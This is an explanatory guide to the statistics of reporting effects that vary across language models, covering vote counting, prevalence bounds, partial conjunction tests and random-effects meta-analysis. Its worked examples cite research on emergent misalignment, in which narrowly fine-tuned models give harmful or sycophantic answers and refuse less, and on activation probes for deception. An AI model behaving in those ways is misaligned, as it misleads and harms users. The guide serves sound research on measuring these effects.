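# How to report findings that hold across language models but vary in size and content

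## What does it mean for a finding to hold across models and still vary?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training adjusts its many internal values, called weights, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a huge body of writing. Many companies and research groups build such models, and anyone who discovers an effect in one usually wants to know whether it occurs in others. Often it does, but its strength or content can differ. A second model might show the effect at half the strength or in a different kind of answer, and a third might barely show it. The sentence "the effect generalises across models" may then be true on one reading and false on another, and readers can't tell from the sentence alone which reading is meant.

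### Models, families and personas

Training usually comes in two stages. Pre-training on a large collection of text produces a base model, which can continue text such as a story or a legal brief in the voice of whichever character is speaking. Post-training then uses example conversations, rewards derived from human ratings, or a written specification of good conduct to turn the base model into something people can use. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this second stage as teaching the model to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A model's persona is the character it expresses in its answers, and the default persona of a post-trained model is the assistant. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it during post-training, and outside researchers use it to experiment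 on open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights.

"Model" is a loose word. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture (the layout of the network), its weights before training, and its training data. Changing any of the three gives a different instance, and each instance is one trained network with fixed weights.

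One product name can cover several versions of a model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, count three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also note that performance on a test of whether a number is prime changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. A chat product may also add hidden instructions, filters and web search to the network, so an effect found in the product may not come from the network.

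A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or ancestry. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Models in the same family can resemble each other for reasons that do not apply to other developers' models.

### Findings in outputs and findings in activations

A behavioural finding concerns what a model writes. Researchers send the model prompts, and a person or a second model scores the replies. A representational finding concerns activations, the numbers a network computes while it reads and writes. At any point in the network, these numbers form a long list, which researchers can treat as a position in a space of many dimensions. They look for directions in that space that correlate with some property of the text or the speaker. Researchers can do behavioural work on any model that answers prompts, but representational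 work needs the activations, which closed commercial products do not supply.

The two kinds of finding can disagree, even within a single model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took two existing detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activations and ran them on honest material: open sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, and a deceptive line that the model was only asked to translate. The detectors often raised false alarms. So a direction that accompanies deceptive text in one dataset may track the topic or tone instead of deception. To show that the direction helps produce the behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change as predicted. The same caution applies when comparing models, since two networks can produce similar answers through different internal processes.

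Two findings recur below, one about representations and one about behaviour. The first is the Assistant Axis, a direction in the activations of three open-weight models that measures how close a model is to its default assistant persona. The traits of that persona differ somewhat from model to model. The second is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured emergent misalignment in eight open-weight models and found large differences in its strength and form.

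### Four parts of a cross-model claim

A claim that an effect holds in several models combines four claims. Occurrence is whether the effect is present in a given model. Direction is whether it raises or lowers the measured quantity. Magnitude is how large it is on a stated scale. Content is which traits, personas or behaviours it consists of.

Suppose researchers fine-tune four models to give very short answers, then check how often the answers contain a fault. Before training, each model gives a faulty answer to 40% of the questions. The models and all the numbers are invented.

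| Model | Occurrence: does the rate change? | Direction | Magnitude (percentage points) | Content: which fault accounts for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Up | 30 | Flattery |
| B | Yes | Up | 30 | Made-up facts |
| C | Yes | Up | 4 | Flattery |
| D | Yes | Down | 30 | Flattery |

All four models react to the training, so a report that the effect occurs in every one of them would be correct. But a reader who took it to mean that short answers make models worse would be wrong about D. Models A and C both get worse, but C so slightly that many users would never notice. A and B get worse by exactly the same amount, but a warning about flattery would not help anyone who works with B. Models that disagree on one part of a finding can still agree on a later part, as A and C do when they share their content despite very different magnitudes. The average change over the four models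 is a rise of 8.5 points, which does not describe any of them well.

The eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested show the same patterns less neatly. They fine-tuned each model on thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. They measured each increase as a share of the largest increase possible, so a behaviour that goes from 20% of answers to 60% scores 0.5. The average score across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

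Two Gemma models had nearly the same overall score, 0.220 for the 12-billion-weight version and 0.217 for the 4-billion one. But on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the larger model scored 0.116 and the smaller 0.005. The finding was therefore about the same size in both models but differed in content. Each score is an average over many datasets, which makes a fluke less likely. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so we don't know how much the gap would change in a second round of training.

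The direction of change also varied in a side measure, the share of prompts that the models refused to answer. After fine-tuning, this share fell in four of the eight models, by as much as 6.3 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B. It rose in all three Gemma models, by up to 3.8 points, and did not change in Qwen3.8-27B. The mean over the eight models is a fall of about one point. These changes are too small to support much of a conclusion, but they show how the mean change can be near zero even when the share changed in most of the models.

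### One model, the tested models, models in general

"Language models deceive their users" could describe one model on one occasion or every model anyone will ever build, and the evidence needed depends on which the writer means.

The most modest claim is an existence proof, which shows that one model did something once. It requires a single case, documented with the name of the system, the date, the prompts and the setting, and a check that the output fits the definition of the behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues are sceptical about most research on closed products, but they accept such products as evidence for this purpose because the conclusion does not depend on the product behaving the same way next month. An existence proof generalises poorly, but it can matter a great deal if the behaviour is dangerous and the product has millions of users. It cannot show how often the behaviour occurs.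 For that, researchers have to repeat the trial many times and make the kind of claim that Gupta and colleagues recommend for behavioural evidence, which is that the behaviour occurs at this rate in this setting, according to this evaluator.

A claim about the tested models needs such a measurement for every model it names, taken under comparable conditions and reported with some statement of uncertainty. The model versions must also stay fixed, which is much easier to guarantee with open weights. A claim of this kind, such as "Seven of these eight models shifted towards misaligned behaviour", requires no assumptions about untested models.

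Only a general claim goes beyond the models in the study, and measuring those models further does not help to support it. The writer has to say which population the claim is about and why the tested models can stand in for the rest. Trott points out that nobody has a clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be, and that the available models exist mainly because someone had a research or commercial use for them. Writers therefore can't rely on random sampling as survey researchers do, and much of the justification has to come from understanding the effect itself. If the effect depends on something that every model in the population shares, that is a reason to expect it in untested models. Trott argues this way about simple mechanisms that keep track of earlier tokens, because they clearly help to predict the next token, which is what these models learn to do.

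One counterexample refutes a claim about all models, but not a claim about most models or what typically happens. Qwen3.8-27B, with its shift of 0.001, looks like a counterexample to the claim that narrow fine-tuning misaligns every open-weight model. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may be the reason for the small shift. It adjusts a small set of added weights, and because of this model's unusual architecture, it reached the attention components, which carry information between tokens, in only 16 of 64 layers. If that explains the result, the experiment refutes the claim that this recipe misaligns every model, but not the claim that every model can become misaligned. A single different recipe that worked on Qwen3.8-27B would show that this model can become misaligned.

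Finding a behaviour in fifty models does not explain why it happens. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, evidence of what the behaviour causes downstream, and evidence of why it happens. For the last, they ask for interventions and tests of rival explanations. A careful causal study of one model may provide that evidence for that model.

### Averages that hide exceptions, lists that hide regularities

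Someone who has results from several models can go wrong by summarising too much or too little.

Psychologists have argued for decades about the first danger as it applies to people. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Speelman and McGann (2020) invented several sets of scores for fifty people who take a test twice. The average improvement is 57.36 points in every set. Everyone improves in the first set, but six people get worse in the last. Even for that last set, a standard significance test gives a probability below one in a thousand that an average gain so large would arise by chance. A teacher choosing a study method would want to know how many people improved, which can't be determined from the average or the test.

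The eight models in the misalignment study shifted by about 0.23 on average, but one hardly shifted and another shifted by more than twice the average. A reader given only the average could conclude that open-weight models share a moderate susceptibility. A study of fifty people has some excuse for printing only a summary, but a report on eight models can list every result on one line.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from the models' differences that they have nothing in common. Trott's own experiment shows how this could happen. He studied attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and looked for heads that concentrate on the immediately preceding token. He used four sizes of Pythia, a suite of small English-language models whose developers also released copies from many stages of training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights,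 and each was trained nine times from different starting values.

In the finished networks, these heads sat in different places. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the training run, and their positions agreed even less across model sizes. Yet they appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after roughly a thousand training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve with training step as its only input accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the leading head attended to the previous token. Onset and strength still varied in an orderly way, with an earlier onset and a higher peak in larger models.

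Position was partly the wrong thing to compare, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Trott lists five respects in which a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another: its function, its position, when it develops, how it connects to other components, and what region it occupies in the space of weights or activations. So "same content" is an incomplete description of a representational finding until the writer says in which respect the content is the same. The evidence here is narrow, since it comes from one suite of models trained on the same data and doesn't test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions. But it shows that networks can differ in many ways and still share a strong regularity.

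A more abstract description is less informative, because a vague enough description fits almost any group of models. "Some component somewhere draws on earlier text" is true of every model of this design, so it is uninteresting. The result about timing is more informative because it could have failed. The heads could have formed early in one training run and late in the next, but they did not.

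## How many models must show an effect before it can be called general?

The number of models needed to call an effect general depends on the claim. Five successes in five models are enough to support the claim that most models in a population have the effect, if the five are a fair sample of that population. Supporting the claim that at least 95% of them have it requires 59 successes in 59 models. A claim about the tested models alone needs no sample, but it needs a better method than counting the models with a statistically significant result.

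### Why counting significant results misleads

A significance test starts from the assumption that a model does not have the effect. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of data at least as extreme as what the researchers observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The power of a test is the probability of a significant result when the effect is real. It depends on the size of the effect and on how much data researchers collect from the model.

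Vote counting means tallying the significant results and treating the tally as the number of models that have the effect. Suppose five models all have the effect and each test has 60% power. The chance that all five results are significant is 0.6^5, or about 8%. The most likely tally is three out of five, which makes the effect look absent in some models even though all five have it. With ten models, the chance that every result is significant falls to 0.6%. Testing each model on more prompts raises the tally, even though the models haven't changed.

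The tally can also be too high. If none of eight models has the effect, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight independent tests will come out significant. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) raises this problem for comparisons of two language-processing programs on many datasets. With 100 independent datasets and no real difference on any of them, the chance of at least one false success is 99.4%.

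A related mistake is to conclude that two models differ because the result is significant in one and not in the other. Each p-value concerns one model, so a claim that the models differ needs a test of the difference between them.

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, simulated small social networks in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they fixed the plan before looking at the results. Each trial had 12 agents with different personas, all run by the same model. For six rounds, the agents wrote short posts about a question of platform policy and voted on one another's posts. In the control condition, they saw only the topic. In the feed condition, each agent also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. Two more conditions added hostile accounts. The core panel had four small models from different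 families, and a separate panel had three larger models. Each model ran every condition on four topics with four random seeds, for a total of 448 trials.

One outcome was survival, the share of agents starting on a given side of the question that were still on it at the end. The feed lowered survival by 3.9 percentage points in the core panel (p = 0.0068) and by 1.0 point in the larger models (p = 0.50). The difference between the panels is 2.9 points, and a rough calculation from the two published confidence intervals gives it a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 6. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, so they don't establish that the feed affects larger models less. Usman and Williamson call the result for the larger models inconclusive.

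The difference between models was clearer within the core panel. Survival fell by 12.5 points in Qwen 3.5 4B and did not change in Gemma 4 E4B, while the estimates for the other two models were smaller than Qwen's. Since every model contributed the same number of trials, Qwen accounts for about four-fifths of the average fall.

### What share of models has the effect?

Psychologists face the same problem with people, and some now estimate how common an effect is instead of testing whether its average differs from zero. In the method described in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021), researchers test each participant separately, count the significant results, and infer the prevalence, which is the share of the population that would test positive in the same experiment. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022)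 lists deep neural networks among the things researchers can study this way.

Suppose that a share θ of all models would test positive, and that researchers draw n of them at random. The chance that all n test positive is θⁿ. With three models and a share of 37%, this chance is 5%, and it is smaller for any lower share. Three positive results out of three therefore support a share above 37%, with 95% confidence. The bound is one-sided, so it puts no upper limit on the share. When some models test negative, the lower bound is the share at which the chance of getting at least the observed number of positive results is 5%.

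Some positive results will be false, so the bound needs a small correction. If γ is the share of models that truly have the effect and α is the false-positive rate, then θ = γ + (1 − γ)α. Solving for γ gives (θ − α)/(1 − α). When α is 5%, this lowers the bound for three out of three from 37% to 34%.

| Models that test positive | Lower bound on the share (95% confidence) | After correcting for false positives |
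|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 53% |
| 7 of 8 | 53% | 50% |
| 8 of 8 | 69% | 67% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 95% |

A single failure in a small sample lowers the bound considerably. With eight models, it falls from 69% to 53%, slightly below the bound for five successes out of five. Five out of five is the smallest perfect record that supports a share above one half, which Ince and colleagues mention as a reasonable meaning of "typical". Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis in all three models they examined. Even if those models were a random sample, the axis could still be missing from more than half of comparable models.

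Ince and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version, which gives a probability for every possible value of the prevalence. It starts by treating all values as equally likely, then updates their probabilities using the number of positive results. If 24 of 30 participants test positive, the best estimate of the prevalence is 79%, with a 96% probability that it lies between 61% and 91%. This is more informative than a lower bound alone, but with three or four models, both versions give a very wide range.

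The method estimates how many models would test positive in this experiment, which may be fewer than the number that have the effect. A model with a small effect can test negative on 50 prompts and positive on 5,000. In simulations by Ince and colleagues, the estimated prevalence depended mostly on the number of trials per participant and hardly at all on the number of participants. A claim that "most models show the effect" is therefore incomplete without the number of prompts per model.

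A count of the models that show an effect may also leave out its direction. In one simulation, the average effect across the population was exactly zero, but some individuals were above zero and others below. With 500 trials each, 32 of 50 simulated participants showed a significant effect, and the estimated prevalence was 62%. A test of the average found no effect. Both results were correct, since most participants had a detectable effect but the increases and decreases cancelled out. To estimate how many models get worse, a researcher has to count only the models that got significantly worse.

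All these bounds assume that the models are independent random draws from the population. Nobody draws language models at random, as Trott points out, and related models are not independent. So the figures in the table are the most that such a record could support.

### How many of the tested models have it?

A researcher who does not want to rely on sampling can make a smaller claim, that at least u of the n tested models have the effect. Benjamini and Heller (2008) published a test for such claims, called the partial conjunction test. The researcher ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and runs a combined test on the rest, as Wang and Owen describe in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (2015).

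Suppose the claim is that at least three of five models show an effect, but only two do. The effect in those two may be so strong that their p-values are close to zero, which could make a combined test of all five models significant on their own. The researcher therefore removes the two smallest p-values, so that the evidence for a third model has to come from the remaining three.

The simplest combined test, the Bonferroni form, multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number of p-values that remain. For example, five models might have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20.

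| Claim | Smallest remaining p-value × number remaining | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.001 × 5 | 0.005 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.004 × 4 | 0.016 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.01 × 3 | 0.03 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.03 × 2 | 0.06 |
| All 5 | 0.20 × 1 | 0.20 |

A vote count would report four models, because four of the p-values are below 0.05. The partial conjunction test supports an effect in at least three. The evidence for the fourth is too weak once the researcher allows for having run five tests, though that model may still have the effect. Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure for identifying which models show the effect. It compares the ordered p-values with thresholds that gradually become less strict, and here it identifies the first three models.

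Fisher's method uses all the remaining p-values instead of only the smallest, so it can combine weak evidence from several models. In the example it gives 0.037 for "at least four", which would support the stronger claim. The two methods differed more when Dror and colleagues compared two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, on seven kinds of text. Only two of the seven differences were significant, but four of the others had p-values between 0.08 and 0.10. Fisher's method supported a real difference on at least five kinds of text, while the Bonferroni form supported only one.

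Fisher's method requires independent tests. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real differences, two-thirds of them in correlated groups. Fisher's method produced at least one false positive in 23% of the runs, far above the intended 5%, while the Bonferroni form did so in 4.6%. Studies of language models usually give every model the same prompts, and the models may share ancestry, so the Bonferroni form is safer for most of these studies.

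If the tests are two-sided, a finding that at least three of five models show an effect could mean two rises and a fall. *Directional replicability* (Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss, 2025) studies the stronger claim that at least r of n effects have the same sign. The usual method is to run the partial conjunction test once for rises and once for falls, take the smaller p-value, and double it, because the researcher had two chances to succeed. The paper proves that doubling is unnecessary when the studies are independent, the test uses the Bonferroni form, and r is greater than (n + 1)/2. With eight models, the condition on r is met by any claim about five or more. When it is met, the tests for rises and for falls cannot both succeed on the same data.

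Their result also lets a researcher choose r after seeing the data. For eight models, the procedure first tests the claim "at least five share a sign", then tests six, seven and eight in turn, stopping if a test fails. The last claim that passed holds with 95% confidence. Unless that claim covers every model, some models may be exceptions. If three of four models get worse and the fourth improves, "at least three of four share a sign" is true, but anyone who uses the fourth model needs to know that it improved.

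### Different sizes or opposite directions

Medical statisticians call an interaction quantitative if a treatment works in the same direction in every group but more strongly in some, and qualitative if it helps some groups and harms others. Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, call the second kind a crossover interaction and note that it usually matters more for treatment. The same is true of language models. If a system prompt reduces errors by 2 points in one model and 20 in another, a developer can use it in both, but if it increases errors in one of them, the developer needs to know which model to leave it out of.

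The standard test for interaction cannot distinguish effects that differ in direction from effects that differ only in size. It takes the distance of each model's estimated effect from the weighted average, divides it by the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in that estimate), squares the result and adds up the squares. In the earlier example, the error rates of four invented models changed by +30, +30, +4 and −30 percentage points. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the sum is 97. If the four true effects were equal, the sum would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the models differ. But the sum would also be large if all four models had got worse by very different amounts.

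Gail and Simon's test divides each effect by its standard error, squares the results, and adds them up separately for rises and falls. The smaller of the two sums is the test statistic. Here the rises add up to 72.6 and the single fall gives 36, so the statistic is 36, well above the critical value of 5.43 for four groups. If the fourth model had changed by −4 instead of −30, the standard test would still give a sum of 37, but Gail and Simon's statistic would drop to 0.64. There would be strong evidence that the effect differs in size but no evidence that it differs in direction. Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* provides an R function that takes only the estimates and their standard errors.

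A study may miss a reversal because its estimates are too imprecise, so finding none does not prove that the effect has the same direction in every tested model. To claim that it does, a researcher needs the directional test with r equal to n, which requires a significant result in the same direction from each model.

Usman and Williamson's main finding shows why the signs of the estimates alone are weak evidence. The feed made the agents' final posts more similar in wording. On a scale where identical posts score 1, average similarity rose by 0.0082 in the core panel (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and by 0.0109 in the larger models (0.0069 to 0.0151). It rose in all three larger models and in three of the four core models. The estimate for the fourth, Gemma 4 E4B, was slightly negative, which could be a real reversal or noise around a very small effect.

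If the feed had no effect on any model, each would be equally likely to show a rise or a fall, and at least three of four would show a rise 31% of the time. The evidence for convergence therefore comes mainly from the pooled estimates and their narrow intervals. Another outcome in the same experiment had three positive estimates out of four but failed the criteria Usman and Williamson had set in advance. They tested whether four hostile accounts would shift opinions more than one account if the agents saw the same number of hostile posts. The criteria were a positive overall result, positive estimates in at least three of the four core families, and positive estimates for at least two-thirds of the topics. Three families had positive estimates, but only two of the four topics did, and the overall interval included zero. In the larger models, only one of three estimates was positive.

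Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, counted directions on much more data. They collected 5,000 messages from people caring for relatives with dementia and had three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and MedGemma-1.5-4b-it) answer each message in four support roles and two control conditions, which produced about 90,000 responses. In the Coach role, for example, the model recommends immediate action, while in the Listen role it reflects the caregiver's feelings and gives no advice.

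Goel and colleagues compared each role with the default condition on nine features of the writing, such as length and politeness, and counted the models with a significant change in the same direction. All three models agreed in 35 of the 36 comparisons. This is good evidence that roles change the style of these three models consistently, but the count doesn't reflect the size of the effect. The Listen role shortened answers by an average of 2.21 standard deviations and lowered their toxicity score by 0.03, and both comparisons counted as three out of three. With 5,000 pairs of answers, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations is enough to be significant.

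Goel and colleagues also ran interaction tests, and the effect of the roles differed significantly between models for all nine features. For most features, the effect differed in size. For example, Listen shortened answers in every model, but by nearly three times as much in Llama as in MedGemma, measured against the average of the two controls.

The risk scores were less consistent. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, checked each answer against a list of faults such as overconfidence and inattention. Goel and colleagues tested whether the scores differed between the four roles for each combination of model and message type, and found significant differences in 10 of 12 cases. That count shows that the role often matters, but not which role is safer. For messages that sought both information and emotional support, the Coach role raised the average score from 0.051 to 0.110 in GPT-4o-mini and from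 0.152 to 0.244 in MedGemma, but lowered it from 0.205 to 0.150 in Llama. All three changes were significant after a correction for multiple tests. A developer who adopted the Coach role because it made Llama safer would have raised the risk scores of the other two models.

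## How should effects of different sizes be summarised?

A report should show each model's effect in a forest plot, or in a table with the same numbers, before giving any summary statistic. The plot has one row per model, with a dot for the estimated effect and a horizontal bar for its 95% interval, and a vertical line marks zero. Readers can see whether the effects cluster, whether one model stands apart, and whether an extreme estimate is too imprecise to mean much. Any single statistic discards some of this information, and a count of the models that show the effect gives a tiny effect the same weight as a huge one.

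Economists and social scientists sometimes use language models to simulate people. For example, they might describe a user who likes taking risks, ask the model what this user would choose, and compare the answers with those for a cautious user. The comparison only works if the description changes choices about risk and leaves other choices alone. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that the description also changes matters of taste, such as whether the user picks a bright orange phone case or a grey one. Even when the model was told that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, between 37.7% and 76.3% of 477 test scenarios still showed a clear shift across five open-weight models.

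Ren and colleagues also collected 26,880 answers from each of eight models through commercial interfaces. They measured how much the risk description influenced choices of style using a standardised ratio, which is zero when there is no influence. The table gives the results for prompts that stated the attitude to risk first. The standard errors and weights were calculated from the published ratios and intervals.

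| Model | Ratio | 95% interval | Standard error | Weight in the pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.022 | −0.017 to 0.069 | 0.022 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.027 | 0.004 to 0.056 | 0.013 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.051 | 0.007 to 0.116 | 0.028 | 14% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.057 | 0.028 to 0.087 | 0.015 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.104 | 0.025 to 0.202 | 0.045 | 8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.137 | 0.038 to 0.233 | 0.050 | 7% |
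| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.153 | 0.030 to 0.285 | 0.065 | 5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.163 | 0.082 to 0.246 | 0.042 | 9% |

### From eight estimates to a mean and a spread

The ratios run from 0.022 to 0.163, but part of that range is noise. A random-effects model separates the noise from real differences between models. It treats the estimate for model j as a sum of three parts:

yⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ

Here μ is the average effect in the population of comparable models, uⱼ is the difference between this model's true effect and that average, and eⱼ is sampling error. The standard deviation of eⱼ is the standard error sⱼ, and the square of sⱼ is the sampling variance. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so GPT-5.5's interval width of 0.109 gives a standard error of 0.028. The standard deviation of uⱼ is τ, the between-model standard deviation. Running more prompts reduces sⱼ but doesn't change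 τ.

The calculation has four steps for k models:

1. Weight each model by wⱼ = 1/sⱼ² and take the weighted mean, ȳ = Σwⱼyⱼ / Σwⱼ. For the eight ratios this is 0.050.
2. Measure the scatter around that mean with Q = Σwⱼ(yⱼ − ȳ)², the same sum that the standard interaction test uses. If all the models had the same true effect, Q would average k − 1, which is 7. Here it is 19.1 (p = 0.008).
3. Convert the excess scatter into τ with τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ], and set τ to zero if the result is negative. This gives τ = 0.033.
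4. Weight the models again, this time by 1/(sⱼ² + τ²), and take the weighted mean as the estimate of μ. Its standard error is one divided by the square root of the sum of these weights. The result is 0.068 with a standard error of 0.016, so the 95% interval runs from 0.037 to 0.099.

Step 3 is the DerSimonian–Laird formula, which Ren and colleagues used. Other estimators of τ can give noticeably different estimates when there are few models.

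The second set of weights is more even than the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the smallest standard error and receives 37% of the weight in step 1, but only 21% in step 4. Even if researchers measure one model's effect precisely, that effect may be far from the average.

Even the new weights are larger for more precise estimates, and in this table the models with the smallest ratios also have the narrowest intervals. The plain average of the eight ratios is 0.089, well above the pooled mean of 0.068. A writer who wants the average of these eight models should use the plain average. The pooled mean estimates the average of a wider population, and it does so well only if a model's precision is unrelated to the size of its effect.

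### What to expect from another model

The interval from 0.037 to 0.099 describes uncertainty about the average. Someone about to use a ninth model needs a prediction interval, which has to allow for the difference between that model and the average as well:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is the critical value from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For eight models, t is 2.447. The formula gives 0.068 ± 2.447 × √(0.033² + 0.016²), or −0.022 to 0.158. Ren and colleagues report −0.021 to 0.157, and rounding accounts for the difference.

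So the average is clearly positive, but the effect in a new model could be close to zero. Most of the interval's width comes from τ. Even if μ and τ were known exactly, the middle 95% of models would range from 0.003 to 0.133, so some models would show almost no influence. The rest of the width comes from estimating μ and τ from eight models. The interval extends below zero, but this is weak evidence that the influence runs the other way in some models, since none of the eight estimates is negative. Ren and colleagues conclude only that a new model family could plausibly show an influence near zero, and they warn against treating the pooled value as a universal constant.

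Adding models narrows the confidence interval around the mean towards zero width. The prediction interval also narrows at first but never becomes narrower than the real spread between models.

The ordinary confidence interval is usually a little too narrow because its formula assumes τ is known. The Hartung–Knapp correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and recalculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the effects. For the eight ratios, this widens the interval for the mean from 0.037–0.099 to about 0.025–0.112, which still excludes zero.

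*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) applied the correction to datasets instead of models. It compared systems that classify emotions without task-specific training with classifiers fine-tuned for the task, on up to ten datasets. The three best systems without this training beat classifiers fine-tuned on a different dataset by an average of 8 to 15 points. However, the advantage over one of the two classifiers was significant only as an average over the tested datasets, and the random-effects analysis did not support it for datasets in general.

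A significant random-effects mean doesn't guarantee the same result on the next dataset, so Piccolo and colleagues claim more than their test supports when they call such a result "generalisable to new datasets". In their comparison with classifiers fine-tuned on the target dataset, the average difference was about one point, but on single datasets either side won by up to 22 points. They also calculate the prediction interval, which directly estimates the range of effects to expect on a new dataset.

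A mean and a τ describe the models well only if the effects form one cluster. In another test, Ren and colleagues asked five open-weight models to choose between two investment funds for a user who had no colour preference. They measured how much a taste for risk increased how often the models chose the more volatile fund, then swapped the colour labels on the two brochures. The swap should have made no difference, but it changed the measured effect by 53.6 percentage points in OLMo-2-32B, 49.9 in Qwen3-32B, 25.6 in Gemma-2-27B, 1.6 in Qwen2.5-32B and −3.2 in Mistral-24B. The mean change is 25.5 points, which is close to the result for Gemma only.

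### Why I² makes a poor headline

Many meta-analyses first report I², the share of the variation between estimates that is not due to sampling error. It equals [Q − (k − 1)]/Q, or zero if Q is below k − 1. For the eight ratios, I² is (19.1 − 7)/19.1, or 63%. When all models have about the same standard error s, I² is roughly τ²/(τ² + s²), so it depends on how many prompts the researchers ran as well as how much the models differ.

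Suppose τ is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The middle column shows how many independent prompts it takes to measure a rate near 50% with the given precision.

| Standard error per model | Prompts | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 625 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 96% |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 99% |

The models differ by the same amount in every row, so I² changes only because the precision of the estimates does. In medicine, where each extra patient costs a lot, studies are rarely precise enough for this to become a serious problem. An extra prompt often costs a fraction of a cent, so a large study of language models can report an I² near 100% for almost any real difference. If τ were only 0.005 and the standard error 0.001, I² would again be 96%, although the models would typically differ from the average by half a percentage point.

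When Ren and colleagues put the user's description in a structured table, I² rose from 63% to 85%, but τ fell slightly, from 0.033 to 0.028. Someone comparing only the I² values would conclude that the table made the models differ more. When they kept the ordinary sentences but put the clause about risk second, τ fell to 0.009 and the prediction interval ran from 0.025 to 0.085. Estimates of τ from eight models are too imprecise to support firm conclusions about these changes, but they do suggest that the spread depends on the prompt format as well as on the models.

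It is better to report τ, the standard deviation between models, in the units of the effect, as in "the ratio averaged 0.068, with a standard deviation of 0.033 between models". Readers can then see that the spread is about half the average. Effects in percentage points are even easier to interpret. The writer should also say which sources of variation the standard errors include, because any that are left out will be counted in τ. For example, if researchers fine-tune each model only once, differences between training runs look like differences between models.

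### When the level differs and when the effect differs

The calculations so far start from one effect per model. Researchers who have the individual answers often fit a mixed model instead, which estimates the average effect and the variation between models together. For model j, with x equal to 0 in one condition and 1 in the other, a simple version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = (α + aⱼ) + (β + bⱼ)x

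The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to the probability of a wrong one. The term aⱼ is a random intercept, which lets some models be more accurate than others in both conditions. The term bⱼ is a random slope with standard deviation τ, which lets the effect of the condition differ from model to model. A mixed model with only the random intercept assumes that the condition changes the log-odds by β in every language model.

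This assumption is easy to miss because both versions "account for differences between models". Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six models could tell their own words from a user's. In each trial, the model either copied a complete word pair or supplied the second word itself, then judged whether that word had come from the user or from itself. The model completed these steps in a single reply in one condition and over four turns of a conversation in the other.

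Overall, splitting the task into turns lowered the odds of copying errors by 83%. Ranjan and colleagues first gave each model its own fixed intercept, then checked the result with random intercepts, which hardly changed the estimate (z = −10.9). But neither analysis allowed the effect of splitting to differ between models, and it plainly did. In Gemma 3 27B, copying errors rose from none to 14.6% (21 of 144 trials).

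Judgements about where a word came from varied even more. For words supplied by the user, accuracy was higher with separate turns in three models, tied at 100% in one, and lower in two. It rose from 94.4% to 100% in Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 100% to 53.5% in Gemma 3 12B, counting only the words Gemma had copied correctly. The random-intercept check gives a single odds ratio of 0.29 for all six models, a large fall in accuracy among trials with the same copying result. That fall can't have occurred in Llama 3.3 70B, which made no errors with separate turns.

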